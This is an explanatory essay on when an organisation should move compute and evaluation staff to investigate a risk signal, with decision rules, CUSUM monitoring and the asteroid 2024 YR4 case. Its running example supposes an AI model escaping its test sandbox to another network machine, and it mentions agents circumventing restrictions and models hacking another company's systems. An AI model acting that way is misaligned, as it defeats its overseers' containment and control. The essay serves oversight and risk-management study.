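# Rules for Reallocating Compute and Evaluation Capacity When a Risk Signal Appears

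## What is being decided

An organisation whose equipment and staff are all busy sometimes receives a warning that it can neither confirm nor dismiss. It then has to decide whether to move some of them off their ordinary work, how many to move, and when to return them. Vaccine makers face this decision when a new strain of influenza appears, and observatories face it when an asteroid's path might cross the Earth's. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face it too, mostly over computer chips and the people who test AI models.

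In a hypothetical case, a developer has every chip in use. Most are training its next model, and others are serving customers. The small team that tests models for dangerous behaviour is busy with a product that goes on sale in two weeks. Then the half-trained next model is tested on repairing a program inside a sealed environment. In 3 of 200 attempts, it gets out and reaches another computer on the company's network. The cause may just be a hole in the seal. The model may also tend to work around obstacles, and that tendency may grow with further training.

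A risk signal is evidence, like this result, that a serious harm has become more likely, but it is too weak to show whether the harm will happen. Routine work is what the chips and testers were doing before the signal arrived.

### Four responses

The company can have its engineers close the hole, note the result and let the training continue. This takes almost no resources, and it is the right choice if the hole fully explains the risk signal.

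The developer can run more tests before it does anything else. Three escapes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere between about 0.3% and 4%, so the testers might run 2,000 attempts to get a more precise estimate. To find out why the model escapes, somebody would also have to read the records and repeat the test in a repaired environment. All of this takes capacity as well. The testers already have a deadline, and the model keeps changing while they study it because training continues.

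The company can also move part of its capacity, for example by giving a tenth of the training chips to the testers and to safety research, work that makes AI models less likely to cause harm. Training then takes longer, and customers get the new model later. Routine work that is delayed or lost for this reason is called displaced work.

Or the company can stop the routine work, here the training run, until somebody has an explanation. If the danger lies in the training itself, only this response removes it at once. But the company still needs people and chips to find the cause, and if it doesn't move any capacity to the testers, the stop may be long. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models had hacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face. The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s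 IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed training a new model over security concerns.

In practice the responses follow one another. A company may decide to test for three days and to stop the run if the escapes continue in the repaired environment. The trigger is the condition for moving capacity, and the release condition is the condition for returning it to routine work. A false alarm is a signal that meets the trigger even though the harm would not have occurred. If a company does not write down both conditions before a signal appears, it has to improvise them afterwards, while the people whose work is about to stop object.

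### Compute, training, inference and evaluation

Compute is the processing capacity of computer chips, here mostly those that train and run AI models. Accounts of AI companies' spending, such as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), usually also count data centres and electricity as compute.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using examples, until the model's answers improve. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. A single answer takes little compute, but questions arrive all day and customers expect a reply within seconds.

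AI companies use inference to serve customers, but also for a good deal of their research. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Much of this work is capability research, which makes AI models more able and includes training new ones. Determining what a chip is being used for therefore requires knowing the purpose of the job as well as whether it is training or inference.

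Evaluation means finding out what a model can do and what it tends to do. Most of the computing in it is inference too, since testers run the model on a task many times and study the results. Evaluation capacity also includes staff, test environments and time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the human work involved. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, needed internal data, benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers to assess how far AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. The process began earlier in the year, according to a statement by one of Anthropic's founders reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and the report appeared on 5 November. Even with this access, METR found that much of the confidential evidence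 had several plausible interpretations.

### Why a rich company runs short

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that only two companies other than banks had larger cash reserves. Yet Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and that it had consistently worked under this constraint, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

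The main reason is lead time. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Data centres have to wait for power connections, permits and chips, all of which Anthropic lists as risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Another reason is that the large cloud companies that rent out computing increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) described Anthropic as struggling to get enough capacity from them.

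Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world's AI computing power in May 2026 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that the leading developers were using less than half of it. Anthropic buys some short-term compute when demand exceeds its own supply, at a higher price per unit. But a company that sees a warning cannot count on renting a large block of chips within days, and it may hesitate to put an unreleased and possibly dangerous model on another company's machines. Its total compute is therefore nearly fixed for the first days or weeks after a signal, so any extra compute for testers has to come from other teams.

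The way developers pay for chips supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion in the version of its prospectus filed on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), and several of its largest compute contracts require it to pay a minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity. An idle chip under such a contract costs nearly as much as a busy one, so when the company moves a chip, it mainly gives up the work the chip would otherwise have done.

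### Where one developer's compute goes

Anthropic's division of compute is unusually well documented because the company had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public. The table shows its spending, which Tom's Hardware worked out from the prospectus. The amounts for free users and for research are estimates.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in first half of 2026 |
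|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| Free users | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% |

The paying customers' share was at most 44% in the first half of 2025. Gan (2026) derives a ceiling of 38% for the whole year from the same prospectus in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of who should give up compute for safety. Spending more than doubled, which suggests that customers did not get less compute in absolute terms, but research grew much faster. The division differs between companies. The estimates that Gan collects for OpenAI put research and development at about three quarters of compute spending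 in 2024 and about half in 2025.

It is harder to say how much of the research is safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 6% includes work on alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Infobae and The Indian Express give it as the safety share of the research compute that AI agents directed, whereas EconoTimes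 took it for the agents' share of all research compute.

The 6% figure is rough and probably low. It depends on best-effort labels, as Gan points out, and Anthropic classed work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally. The figure is also a poor measure of effort, since safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model. An exact classification may not even be possible. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for one and would rather count too much work as capability research than too little.

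With these reservations, combining the two sets of figures gives 6% of roughly two thirds, or about 4% of Anthropic's total compute spending. Doubling that share would take about a sixteenth of the compute in the research row of the table, or about a seventh of what paying customers use. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because it combines figures for one week with figures for half a year, and chip use with dollars. Still, it suggests that a developer could give its testers several times their usual compute and keep most of the training going.

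In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of the report they would like every developer to publish. In its illustrative figures, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to customers, 4% to other research, and 4% to classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The largest remaining entry is 7% for idle chips. These should not all be treated as a reserve, because some idleness is hard to avoid in a large installation, where machines fail and jobs do not fit together exactly.

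### How far capacity can be converted

Operators can move chips from one job to another quickly. A long training run saves its state at intervals, so an operator can stop it, load something else and later resume from the last saved point. The run loses whatever it computed after that point. The switch takes minutes for a small job and may take hours for one that spans thousands of chips. Computer centres use the term pre-emption for stopping a running job so that a more urgent one can use the machine.

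Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a prospectus passage that Gan quotes, and it has written software that distributes work across four families of chips from different makers. But it also warns investors that its leased or dedicated infrastructure could turn out to be poorly suited to its needs. A program tuned for one family of chips may run poorly on another, and a cluster built for training may not be good for serving customers.

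A vaccine plant takes weeks or months to switch from one vaccine to another. Most influenza vaccine grows in hens' eggs, which the manufacturer has to order long in advance. For a new strain, the manufacturer needs a suitable seed virus, then has to finish or discard the batches in progress, clean the line, and test the new product before anyone receives a dose. The line can make only one vaccine at a time, and the manufacturer cannot pause a half-finished batch and resume it later.

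Trained staff take even longer to reassign. An engineer who keeps training runs going can help a testing team within days, for example by setting up machines, but few people have the experience to judge whether three escapes out of 200 reveal a tendency or a faulty seal. Hospitals have the same problem with intensive care, where an extra bed is of little use without a nurse who can run the equipment. This is one argument for reserved capacity, which an organisation sets aside for urgent work before any signal appears.

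The different speeds matter because a response usually needs several kinds of capacity together. The developer in the example could give its testers ten thousand chips by the evening, but if there are six testers and all of them have deadlines, most of those chips will sit idle.

### What a rule has to weigh

Any rule for moving capacity has to deal with five quantities, even if the people who apply it never write them down.

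The probability of harm is the chance that the harm will occur, given everything known, including the signal. People easily confuse it with how alarming the signal looks. Three escapes from test environments look alarming, but if the company's environments often leak, the escapes are weak evidence about the model.

The size of the harm is how much people would lose if it happened. An escape that ends on an empty test machine does little harm. If the model could copy itself out of the company, the loss might be very large and irreversible, so even a small probability deserves attention. It also matters who bears the loss, because a delayed product hurts the developer, while much of the damage from a dangerous one would fall on others.

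Lead time is the time between the decision to move capacity and the first useful result. The slowest necessary part determines it, so an AI developer's lead time often depends more on testers than on chips.

The switching cost consists of conversion, restarting and displaced work. The organisation incurs it even if the alarm is false, and incurs some of it again when it moves the capacity back.

How much protection the company loses by deciding later depends on when the danger can arise. Suppose it can arise only once customers use the new model, the release is eight weeks away, and a proper investigation takes three weeks. The company can then spend up to five weeks on tests that use fewer resources and still finish the investigation before the release, provided the three-week estimate is sound. If the danger can arise inside the company during training, the company does not have those five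 weeks, because further testing prolongs its exposure.

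## How strong a signal must be before capacity moves

Weather forecasters worked out long ago how to combine most of these quantities in a single calculation. A road authority, for instance, can send out gritting lorries tonight at a known cost, or leave them in the depot and risk accidents if ice forms.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose that protection costs C and completely prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Over many such evenings, someone who always protects pays C each time, whether or not ice forms, while someone who never protects loses an average of pL per evening. Protection is therefore cheaper in the long run whenever p is greater than C/L.

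Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this reasoning to Anders Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier's 1955 article. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, cites work by Thompson (1952) and Allan Murphy (1977). Forecasters still use the rule. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to six-hour forecasts of extreme rain to estimate how much the forecasts would save users with different values of C/L.

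Moving capacity seldom prevents the whole loss. Let e be the fraction it prevents, and let C be the switching cost. A company that moves capacity pays C for certain and still suffers the remaining loss, (1 − e)L, with probability p. Its average cost is C + p(1 − e)L, against pL for a company that does nothing. The first sum is smaller when C is less than peL, so the company should move when

p > C/(eL).

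Richardson gets the same result by dividing the cost of acting by the part of the loss that action can prevent.

If a move costs $100 million and would halve a loss of $2 billion, it protects $1 billion, so it is worth making only if the probability of the loss is above 10%. At 8%, the move saves $80 million on average, which is less than it costs, while at 15% it saves $150 million. A longer lead time raises this threshold because the move then prevents less of the loss. If the testers' first results would arrive so late that the move prevented only a quarter of the loss, the threshold would rise to 20%. If the move prevented less than a twentieth, the threshold would exceed 100%, and no signal could justify the move.

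A small move can have a lower threshold than a large one. Suppose the company could first spend $10 million on the most useful tests and prevent $200 million of the loss, a tenth of the total. That step is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 5%. Spending the remaining $90 million would prevent a further $800 million, so it is worthwhile only above about 11%. If the probability is between 5% and about 11%, the company should make only the small move.

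Thresholds in ordinary business are often low. The studies that Richardson collects put C/L at 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin grower who protects the crop at a 3% chance of rain will do so unnecessarily about 97 times in 100, but is still right to protect it. A company that moves capacity at a probability of just over 10% should likewise expect about nine false alarms for every real danger, so a large number of false alarms does not prove that the trigger was badly set.

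Testers should also report a probability, not just "alarm" or "no alarm", because users of the report have different costs. In Richardson's example of rain forecasts five days ahead, users with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from a yes-or-no forecast, while probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users. In a small example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer with a 30% chance of containing a fault should go to review if the review costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%.

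### From a signal to a probability

The rule uses the probability of harm after the signal, which depends on what the company believed before. Suppose the developer whose half-trained model escaped from its test environment had initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The test result raises that chance to a 10% threshold, or odds of 1 to 9, only if the result is at least 5.4 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. This figure, called the likelihood ratio, is the most useful measure of a signal's strength.

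If the company's environments leak in one test series out of four regardless of which model is tested, the ratio cannot exceed 4, even if a dangerous model would escape every time. The probability then rises to at most about 7.5%, which is too low for the full move but high enough for the $10 million step.

### Signals that arrive over time

Many signals build up slowly. Suppose the developer's monitors normally log 2 incidents a week in which an AI agent gets around a restriction, and the developer fears the rate has risen to 4. One week with a high count is weak evidence of an increase, but if the developer waits for a year of counts, the harm may already have happened.

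*A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* (Coleman) describes a similar problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met at the US government's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. An inspector who has planned a fixed number of trials may have a clear result long before the last one. Abraham Wald's solution, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), was to weigh the evidence after every observation and stop as soon as it was strong enough either way.

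If incidents occur independently, a week with n incidents is 2ⁿ × 0.135 times as likely at a rate of 4 a week as at a rate of 2. This ratio is 0.54 for a week with 2 incidents, which is mild evidence that the rate is normal, and 4.3 for a week with 5. The tester multiplies the weekly ratios. If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real rise, the tester raises an alarm when the product reaches about 18 and gives the all-clear when it falls to about 0.105. Between those values, the tester waits for another week's count. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

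Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each week then adds 0.693 times its incident count, minus 2, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the feared rate to the normal rate. The two limits become 2.89 and −2.25. Four weeks with 2 incidents each add up to −2.46, which is below the lower limit, so the test ends with an all-clear.

That works for a batch of shells, which doesn't change, but a model in training may become dangerous in week five. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, handles this by never letting the total fall below zero, so later incidents don't first have to cancel out a long quiet period. With an alarm threshold of 3, the calculation runs as follows.

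| Week | Incidents | 0.693 × incidents − 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.614 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.465 | 1.544 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.158 | 3.702 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.772 | 4.474 |

The total crosses the threshold in week four. An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares each observation with the threshold separately. On this scale it would need 8 incidents in a single week to raise an alarm, so it would have missed the whole run. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that such failures occur because the method ignores past observations, which matters most when the change is small.

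An alarm in week four is good evidence that the incident rate has risen. It doesn't give the probability of serious harm, since the incidents may be trivial. Somebody still has to estimate that probability before the company can apply the cost–loss rule.

### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold detects a real rise sooner but produces more false alarms. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, after 500 observations the average of a noisy series shifts slightly. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

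*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that, for a threshold h, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The average delay is roughly h divided by the total's weekly gain once the rate has doubled, which is 0.772 here. This approximation improves as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Approximate delay after a real doubling |
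|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 7 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 3 | at least 20 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| 4 | at least 55 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 5 | at least 148 weeks | 6.5 weeks |

Raising the threshold by one point adds about nine days of delay and nearly triples the guaranteed time between false alarms. Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. A company can therefore choose how to trade delay against false alarms, but no other method will give it both fewer false alarms and a shorter worst-case delay, at least where the counts are independent and the rates before and after the change are known.

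The choice of threshold again depends on the costs of false alarms and delay. If every alarm leads to a $100 million move, a threshold of 3 could cost up to $260 million a year in false alarms, and a threshold of 5 up to $35 million. If a real rise occurs once in five years, the higher threshold would save up to $1.1 billion over those five years and delay one detection by 2.6 weeks. It would be the better choice unless a week of delay cost more than about $430 million. A company can also set two thresholds, running further tests at a total of 3 and moving capacity at a total of 5.

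A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually produce a false alarm. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm for AI agents that use search and other tools. The chance that it ever goes off while the risk is acceptable is at most δ. It goes off when a running measure of evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% chance. The operator can check the measure after every step and stop the agent or call in a human. Repeating an ordinary significance test every week gives no such protection, since each test is another opportunity for a false alarm.

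### Where the rules break

The 10% threshold is of little use when experts disagree about the probability. If one expert says 2% and another says 30%, their average is 16%, and the company should move capacity. If the company instead averages the logarithms of their odds, also a respectable method, it gets 8.6% and should not move it. According to *Every pooling rule has its world*, four of the formulas it compares always lead to the same decision when the cost is half the loss, which makes the threshold 50%. At the lower thresholds typical of large harms, they can lead to different decisions.

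*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) advises analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or experts cannot agree. A company must still decide what to do, because leaving capacity where it is would also be a decision. It can at least check whether the disagreement affects that decision. If every serious estimate lies between 0.1% and 5%, the $100 million move is not justified under any of them.

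Very large losses cause a different problem by pushing the threshold close to zero. If the loss is $10 trillion instead of $2 billion, the threshold for the same move falls to 0.002%. Nobody can tell a probability of 0.002% from one of 0.001%, and nearly any signal would justify moving everything. For losses without a price, Richardson replaces money with preferences. The decision-maker states how likely the worst outcome must be before they would prefer a guaranteed cost to the gamble. This works for a farmer who bears the loss, but it is harder to defend when a company states the preference and strangers bear most of the harm.

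A fixed ceiling on risk removes the need to put a value on the harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of when a developer should pause, shows that a pause under such a ceiling must begin before the hazard exceeds the ceiling, last long enough for safety research to make resumed work acceptable, and fit within the developer's lead. In one of its calculations, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of research, but the lead allows only 12. A ceiling can therefore rule out every available pause, and the company must still decide what to do.

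Rare events often have no baseline. If the developer has gone 100 weeks without an escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100 weeks, so the first escape wouldn't necessarily mean that something has changed. Public records are no substitute for a baseline. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles over 128 months in a database built largely on news reports. More than half of those months had no incidents, and the reports came on average 170 days late. They conclude that count-based triggers are inadequate and that expert panels should judge what stage a type of harm has reached, with statistics as an aid.

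Counts also rise when people use a system more or report incidents more often. Mengesha and colleagues searched an incident database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 range came from only 12 entries. Some of these combined many people's cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A CUSUM would raise an alarm on such figures whether or not chatbots had become more dangerous.

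A company can easily correct for part of this internally. In a week with twice the usual number of agent runs, the tester should subtract 4 instead of 2. If week four in the example had been such a week, its 6 incidents would have brought the total to only 1.70. Better detection is harder to correct for, because a new monitor may find incidents that the old one missed.

Finally, people may stop responding after repeated false alarms. Carnation, Washington, lies below a dam whose siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

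Research is divided on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that about 74% of US tornado warnings over a five-year period were false. They found that residents of counties with higher actual false-alarm rates were less likely to take protective action, although the actual rate didn't predict how many false alarms residents thought there had been. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter found more deaths and injuries where false alarms had been common. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no link between actual false-alarm rates and protective action in the southeastern United States, and they think in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that the worry may be overblown.

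Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports a controlled experiment on road salting in which false alarms had a moderate effect. Participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when the share of false recommendations rose from 64% to 68%, a difference of 9 more false alarms and 2 more correct alarms.

These studies concern households and volunteers. The effect may be smaller inside a company, where engineers work under instruction and can learn afterwards why an alarm was false, but it is still worth including in the calculation. If repeated false alarms make staff respond so slowly that a move prevents 40% of the loss instead of 50%, the threshold rises from 10% to 12.5%. Raising the threshold also has drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes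 how US forecasters issued fewer false alarms but missed more storms and gave less warning. Explaining each false alarm has fewer drawbacks, and the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends such openness as a way to keep people's trust.

### Minimax regret

The minimax regret rule, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, can be used when the probability is unknown. It selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here means how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have.

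In the $100 million example, a company that moves and sees no harm has a regret of $100 million. A company that stays put and suffers the harm loses $2 billion. Moving would have limited its total loss to $1.1 billion, so its regret is $900 million. The rule therefore favours moving. With two options like these, it always gives the same answer as the cost–loss rule with the probability of harm set at 50%.

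This equivalence also shows the rule's main weakness, which is that its result does not depend on the strength of the signal. The company would move on a rumour as readily as on 50 escapes, and would have moved before any signal arrived. The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the company could also rush the model to market, gaining $850 million if it is harmless and losing $5 billion if it isn't. The largest regret from moving is now $950 million, because the company might have missed that gain, while the largest regret from staying put is still $900 million. The rule therefore switches from moving to staying put, even though the only change is the addition of a reckless option.

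The rule is more useful when the company applies it only to the probabilities that its experts defend. At the low end of that range, 2%, moving capacity loses $80 million on average, and at the high end, 30%, it gains $200 million. The rule favors moving because the largest possible regret is $80 million if the company moves capacity and $200 million if it doesn't. New evidence that narrows the range can change the answer.

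### Precautionary rules

A precautionary rule requires action when a grave harm is plausible, even if nobody has shown that it is probable. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise in Meta's safety framework to "pause development while we investigate" if a model appears to be uniquely capable of enabling one of the listed threat scenarios. The investigation would check whether other barriers still prevent the catastrophe. The trigger includes no probability, so nobody can delay the pause by arguing about how likely the harm is. According to the evaluation, more detail on how development stops would still be useful.

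Supporters can point out that the cost–loss rule minimises average cost over many decisions, and that a company which causes an irreversible disaster won't have many more decisions to average over. Carter makes a similar allowance for people with little capital, who may sensibly protect themselves more often than the rule requires because a run of early losses could ruin them.

The most serious objection is that the response may itself carry a grave risk. If the company takes its testers off the product that goes on sale in two weeks, a danger in that product may go unnoticed. A pause may also let a less careful rival get ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this for countries developing superintelligence. In one of its scenarios, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to catch up. A rule that forbids every plausible grave risk would forbid both pausing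 and continuing to train. To choose between them, someone has to compare how likely and how bad the two risks are, which the rule was meant to avoid.

Caution also costs more in routine use. Carter calculated the expense of different strategies for aircraft operations at Seattle, using forecasts of cloud height and visibility. Always preparing for weather one category worse than forecast would have cost operators 13.2% of the protectable losses for cloud height, compared with 10.3% under the long-run rule. For visibility, the figures were 11.7% and 7.7%. The extra expense may be justified when the harm is irreversible, but it is hard to justify for every incident in a monitoring log.

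A company that adopts a precautionary trigger should therefore limit it to a short list of irreversible harms and use the cost–loss rule for everything else. It also needs a separate threshold for moving capacity back, because an investigation can rarely prove that a danger is absent.

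## Looking harder before acting: telescopes and asteroid 2024 YR4

When the probability of harm is close to the threshold, improving the estimate often takes fewer resources than moving capacity. Astronomers who watch for asteroid impacts routinely redirect telescopes first and leave more expensive measures until they know the orbit better. Telescope time costs far less than a space mission to deflect an asteroid. They did this in early 2025, when they estimated that asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032.

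### From discovery to all-clear

A survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth, so it was already growing fainter. Monitoring systems at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) soon found a small chance of a collision on 22 December 2032. Astronomers estimated its diameter at 40 to 90 metres. At the upper end of that range, the blast could do damage up to 50 kilometres away.

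The table combines figures from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, with figures from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and ESA's dated updates.

| Date | NASA's estimate | ESA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | about 0.05% |
| About 21 January 2025 | 0.5% | 0.99% |
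| 29 January | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 19–21 February | 1.5%, then below 1% | 1.4%, then 0.16% |
| 24–25 February | 0.004% | 0.001% |

The estimated probability of impact passed 1% on 27 January. At that level, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies, has to issue a warning if the object is larger than about 10 metres. Two days later, IAWN issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), its first such warning outside an exercise. It said the probability might rise to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1%.

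More expensive responses have their own thresholds. According to UN-SPIDER's *Near Earth Objects*, preparations on the ground begin when the probability of an impact within 20 years reaches 10%. A second international body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, should start planning missions when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met this condition at the central size estimate of about 60 metres. But on 5 February the group decided that it was too early to recommend missions and that it would look again around the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view. Borzych explains that the thresholds are guidance, and that NASA expected to lose little time by waiting.

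According to the summary of its *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), IAWN also planned to issue another notice if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to follow. The last condition covered the possibility that observations would end before the risk was resolved.

Moonlight stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. NASA's estimate of the impact probability then peaked at 3.1% after its analysts added just two new positions, each from a different telescope. Further measurements brought the estimate below 1% over the next two days, and IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February.

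A collision with the Moon was still possible, and NASA's estimate of its probability rose from 3.8% in spring 2025 to 4.3% in June, after a measurement by the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). JWST observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated that it will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre in 2032, give or take 800. They also ruled out an impact on the Earth for the next 100 years. NASA and ESA have put the probability of a lunar impact at zero since 5 March 2026, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

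### Who could redirect the telescopes

Astronomers observed 2024 YR4 by using telescope time they already had or requesting more, because nobody could order the world's observatories to look at it. Julia de León could observe it with a 10.4-metre telescope in the Canary Islands because she already had time there for hazardous asteroids. Melissa Brucker used an hour of "target of opportunity" time, which an observatory grants in advance for events that may not happen, on one of the 10-metre Keck telescopes in Hawaii. An ESA astronomer requested new time on the Very Large Telescope in Chile on a Sunday evening, received approval on Monday and had data on Tuesday morning.

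As the asteroid faded, the work passed from small telescopes to ones of about 2 metres and then to the largest on Earth. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, counted 504 observations from 63 stations. IAWN had observers share their schedules so that they didn't duplicate work on scarce telescopes. It still wanted two or three telescopes observing in each period, because a systematic error in one would otherwise go unnoticed. At the February meeting, astronomers agreed to request time on the largest telescopes and to use it only if the impact probability stayed high.

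Webb observed 2024 YR4 using director's discretionary time, hours that the observatory reserves for urgent requests. *Director's Discretionary Time Observations*, from STScI, the institute that operates Webb, limits these hours to time-critical observations that cannot plausibly wait for the regular round of proposals. For the yearly cycle that began in July 2025, STScI added that its staff would check every request for urgency and reject non-urgent ones without further review.

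*JWST as a Planetary Defense Asset* (Rivkin, MacLennan and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the team's visits between March and May 2025 took roughly 4 hours of observing time, or about 10 hours of telescope time including pointing and instrument changes. For comparison, the next yearly cycle offered about 8,500 hours of prime observing, according to *JWST Cycle 4 TAC Results* (Moro-Martín and Blacker, 2025). The hours came from a reserve, so any work they displaced would have been other urgent requests. Borzych doesn't name a ground-based programme that lost time, but many of the observers were using time meant for near-Earth asteroids, so other asteroids probably received less attention.

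Webb first observed the asteroid on 8 March, twelve days after the risk to the Earth had almost vanished. The team had kept its observing time to demonstrate what the telescope could do, and it narrowed the estimate of the asteroid's diameter to 60 metres, plus or minus 7. This was useful practice, but it also shows that capacity can stay assigned to an emergency that has ended unless somebody sets a condition for releasing it.

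The most informative instrument, NASA's Goldstone radar in California, never observed the asteroid. It could have reached it only until about 29 December, when the asteroid's importance was not yet clear and the radar's three operators were away for the holidays. According to Borzych, a radar measurement might have made the impact probability negligible before any warning was necessary. NASA has since tried out automatic alerts at level 1 of the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. Asteroids reach that level two or three times a year. Most such alerts will be false alarms, but a low trigger makes sense because responding takes only a few hours of observing.

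### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

From a few weeks of observations, astronomers calculate the many orbits that fit, which place the asteroid somewhere in a long region of space on the day of the possible impact. The impact probability is roughly the share of this region that the Earth covers, weighted by how likely each position is. New observations shrink the region. As ESA explained when the estimate was near its peak, the Earth then fills a larger fraction of the region as long as it is still inside, so the probability rises. Once the Earth lies outside the region, the probability drops to zero.

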